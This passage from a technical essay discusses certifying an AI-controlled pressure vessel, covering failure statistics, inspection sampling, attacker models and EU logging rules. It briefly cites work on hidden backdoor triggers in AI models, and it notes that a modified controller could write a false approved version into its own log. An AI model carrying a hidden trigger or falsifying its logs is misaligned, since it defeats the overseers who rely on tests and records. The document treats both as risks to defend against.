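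It is very hard to show that ε is this small. Suppose the model was right at every reading for a year. At 95 percent confidence, this shows only that ε is below about 10⁻⁷. With that value, the guarantee for the following year is only 5 percent. Showing that ε is below 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence would take about 95 years without an error.

Even that calculation assumes that errors at different readings are independent. This is reasonable for stray bit flips but not for drift, because once a sensor has drifted, every reading is wrong until somebody fixes it. For drift, a better figure is the chance that a sensor goes out of tolerance between two calibrations, which a manufacturer can estimate from thousands of returned sensors.

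Independence matters even more for redundant parts. If two sensors each fail on one day in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

Suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a power surge, that disables both. These shared failures have a probability of 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per day. Independent failures of both sensors on the same day add (0.95 × 10⁻³)², or about 10⁻⁶. Both sensors now fail together about once in 54 years, fifty times as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

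A third sensor with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Halving the share of common failures would nearly halve the total. The vessel's builder should therefore buy a separate power supply before another sensor.

Inspection figures are also easy to overestimate. Suppose the plant has 100 seals on housings, cabinets and junction boxes, five of them are broken, and an inspector checks ten at random. The chance of missing all five is

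(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96),

or about 58 percent. The inspector would have to check 45 seals to bring it below 5 percent.

A certifier can add these figures to get an upper bound on the chance that at least one condition fails, whether or not the conditions are independent. If each of the certificate's ten conditions (the world model, the fallback and the eight record assumptions) fails with probability at most 0.1 percent in a year, the claim fails with probability at most 1 percent. But the sum can't be calculated if any condition lacks a figure, and several rows have no figure once they have to cover deliberate attacks.

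### Why attackers need different treatment

A failure rate describes how often something happens when nobody is trying to cause it, but an attacker chooses the conditions. The 58 percent in the seal example assumes that five seals broke at random, whereas an operator who wants P1's key needs to break only one. The inspector then misses it 90 percent of the time. If the inspector always starts at the front gate, the operator can choose a seal at the back, and the chance of a miss rises to 100 percent.

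Past performance is weak evidence for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone can hide a weakness in an AI model so that finding it is computationally infeasible without knowing its trigger. The doctored pressure sensor that responded only to ultrasound worked on the same principle. A million clean tests show that the trigger is rare in ordinary use, but not that it is rare when an attacker is present. Dalrymple and colleagues add that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

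Probabilities remain valid when the defender makes the random choice. If the inspector chooses ten of 100 seals at random each month, a seal that the operator broke has a 10 percent chance of being among them, whatever the operator does. The chance that it escapes every inspection falls to 28 percent over twelve months, provided that the operator can't restore it. The same reasoning applies to the random choice between ten supposedly identical sensors. The inspector should check the few seals that protect keys on every visit and sample only the rest at random.

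No comparable figure exists for the chance that the operator will try to bribe a witness or that the controller will find an untested route to the log, so a certifier who enters a number such as "0.1 percent" in those rows is making it up.

### Alternatives to a probability

The certifier could instead state an attacker budget. For key secrecy, the certifier could write that the module protects its keys against two people with $50,000 of equipment and one hour of access. A laboratory can test this claim, and a reader can compare it with what is at stake. If one month's lost production costs the operator $2 million, a $50,000 attack is cheap, and the certifier should ask for more protection.

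Attacker budgets go out of date, as TEE.fail showed. They also measure only part of an attacker's means, since the operator already has the access that an outsider would have to buy. The certificate should therefore date the budget and specify access, time and skill separately.

A worst-case bound is another alternative, and it requires no assumption about what the attacker will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions and requiring the safety property to hold for all of them. The vessel's engineers can treat a falsified sensor the same way, by assuming that P1 always reads low by 1.2 bar, the largest error that the comparison with temperature and inflow can miss. With a limit of 8.0 bar on recorded pressure, the gas reaches at most 8.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 10.0 bar. The engineers can then delete the first entry in the third column of the accuracy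 row, because a falsified P1 alone can no longer let the gas exceed its pressure limit.

This protection lowers the working pressure by 0.6 bar at all times, whether or not anyone attacks. It also needs a trustworthy source to compare P1 with. If every instrument could be false, the certificate can rely only on the plant's physical limits, which are sometimes enough. If the one-cubic-metre vessel can never hold more than 300 moles of gas, and the heater can't warm it above 400 kelvin (127°C), the pressure can't exceed 9.98 bar. A certificate based on these limits would need evidence about the gas supply and the heater, but no pressure readings. Many processes need more gas or heat than this, so their certificates have to rely on the records.

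The certificate can also state a condition without giving its probability, such as "provided that at most one witness is dishonest". This avoids invented figures and lets readers judge the condition from what they know about the witnesses. Similarly, seL4's claim about secrets covers only the channels in its hardware model.

Writing a condition takes its author no effort. "Provided that nobody interferes with the sensor" would make almost any vessel certifiable, but would leave the whole risk with a reader who can't check whether the condition holds. Readers also forget conditions, as they forgot that the guarantees of trusted execution environments don't cover physical attacks. A bare condition is acceptable only if someone vouches for it, rechecks it and lets it lapse, so the table has columns for these.

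For the vessel, a mixture seems best. Failure rates suit drift, lost messages and power cuts. The engineers should use worst-case bounds wherever the plant can tolerate the lost pressure, probably including for P1's accuracy. Dated budgets suit the modules that hold keys, and bare conditions suit collusion, for which nothing better exists. The certificate should keep these separate rather than combine them into one score, because a reader who distrusts the operator will ignore the failure rates and look at the third column.

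### What the law requires of a log

Complying with the law may not cover much of this table. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12* intends these logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and help users monitor operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. Zhao objects that it doesn't specify which records, from which writers, would settle a given claim.

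In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty because standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Annex I includes the EU's law on pressure equipment, so the later date probably applies to the vessel. The amended rules count any component whose failure endangers people as a safety component, and this controller's failure clearly could endanger them. That holds even though its operator might argue that the controller only optimises production, which the rules don't treat as a safety function.

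Some controllers will be exempt from the duty for much longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the deadline, later units of the same model need no additional certification as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A plant could install such a controller in 2032 without the logs that Article 12 requires.

Two draft standards would fill in the details. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote in November 2025. It requires logging functions to represent events accurately and documentation to justify the accuracy of any timestamps. The organisation has to identify its own needs for integrity protection. The draft lists checking the log for tampering only among the steps that logging "can include". It also allows the logger to be part of the AI system itself, which separation is meant to rule out. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a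 summary by a German engineering association, adds that each organisation's governance scheme sets who may read, write or delete logs. For the vessel, that scheme would belong to the operator.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, is a little closer to what the vessel needs. It counts as events both changes in sensor values and expected changes that don't occur, so a missing reading could become an entry. It also has a clause on protecting logs. But it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from logs that the AI system generates automatically, whether the system matched the version placed on the market. A modified controller could write the approved version number into its own log. This definition addresses software identity without requiring attestation, and completeness without requiring a second writer. It does not address origin, key secrecy or separation.

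In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was final, and both were still going through approval in September. CEN lists May 2027 as the publication date for its standard. In October, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reported the first harmonised standard under the Act, which covers quality management rather than logging. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so an operator could be presumed to comply with Article 12 with a log that supports few of the eight record assumptions.

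The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive of 2014, an older law, requires more. It covers devices such as gas meters and taximeters, which determine how much people pay. The directive had to account for cheating, because either the seller or the buyer can gain from a false reading.

| Assumption | Article 12 | ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) | Measuring Instruments Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
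| Accuracy | Untouched | Accurate logs, but no limit on sensor error | Maximum error for each type of instrument |
| Origin | Untouched | Labels for sources, without signatures | Identifying marks on the instrument |
| Integrity | Untouched | The organisation identifies its own needs | Protection against accidental and intentional corruption |
| Completeness | Automatic logging of relevant events | Events that the organisation selects by risk | A total on utility meters that nobody can reset during use |
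| Timing | Start and end times, for some biometric systems | Justified timestamp accuracy | Largely untouched |
| Software identity | Events that may reveal a substantial modification | Labels for components | Critical software that the instrument can identify |
| Key secrecy | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Separation | Untouched | Untouched, since the logger may be inside the AI system | Connected devices must not distort the measurement |

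The Directive also requires that interventions in critical parts leave evidence. Its running total works like the vessel's maximum pointer, because it preserves the sum even if individual readings are lost. The Directive doesn't cover a pressure sensor that controls a heater, but the vessel's certifier could borrow its requirements. The certificate would still have to state the assumptions about key secrecy and most of those about timing.

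Under Article 44 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a certificate for a system in an Annex I product can last up to five years. The body that issued it must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the Act's requirements and the provider doesn't correct this in time. Five years is about twenty of the vessel's 90-day inspection periods, so the legal certificate could remain valid long after several entries in the table had lapsed.

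A substantial modification also requires a new assessment. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Retraining the controller on last year's log would often qualify. Replacing P1 with an identical sensor under a planned procedure would not, although it requires a new key and a new calibration. The key secrecy row lapses the day someone publishes a cheaper way to extract keys from the vessel's module, even if the AI system has not changed.
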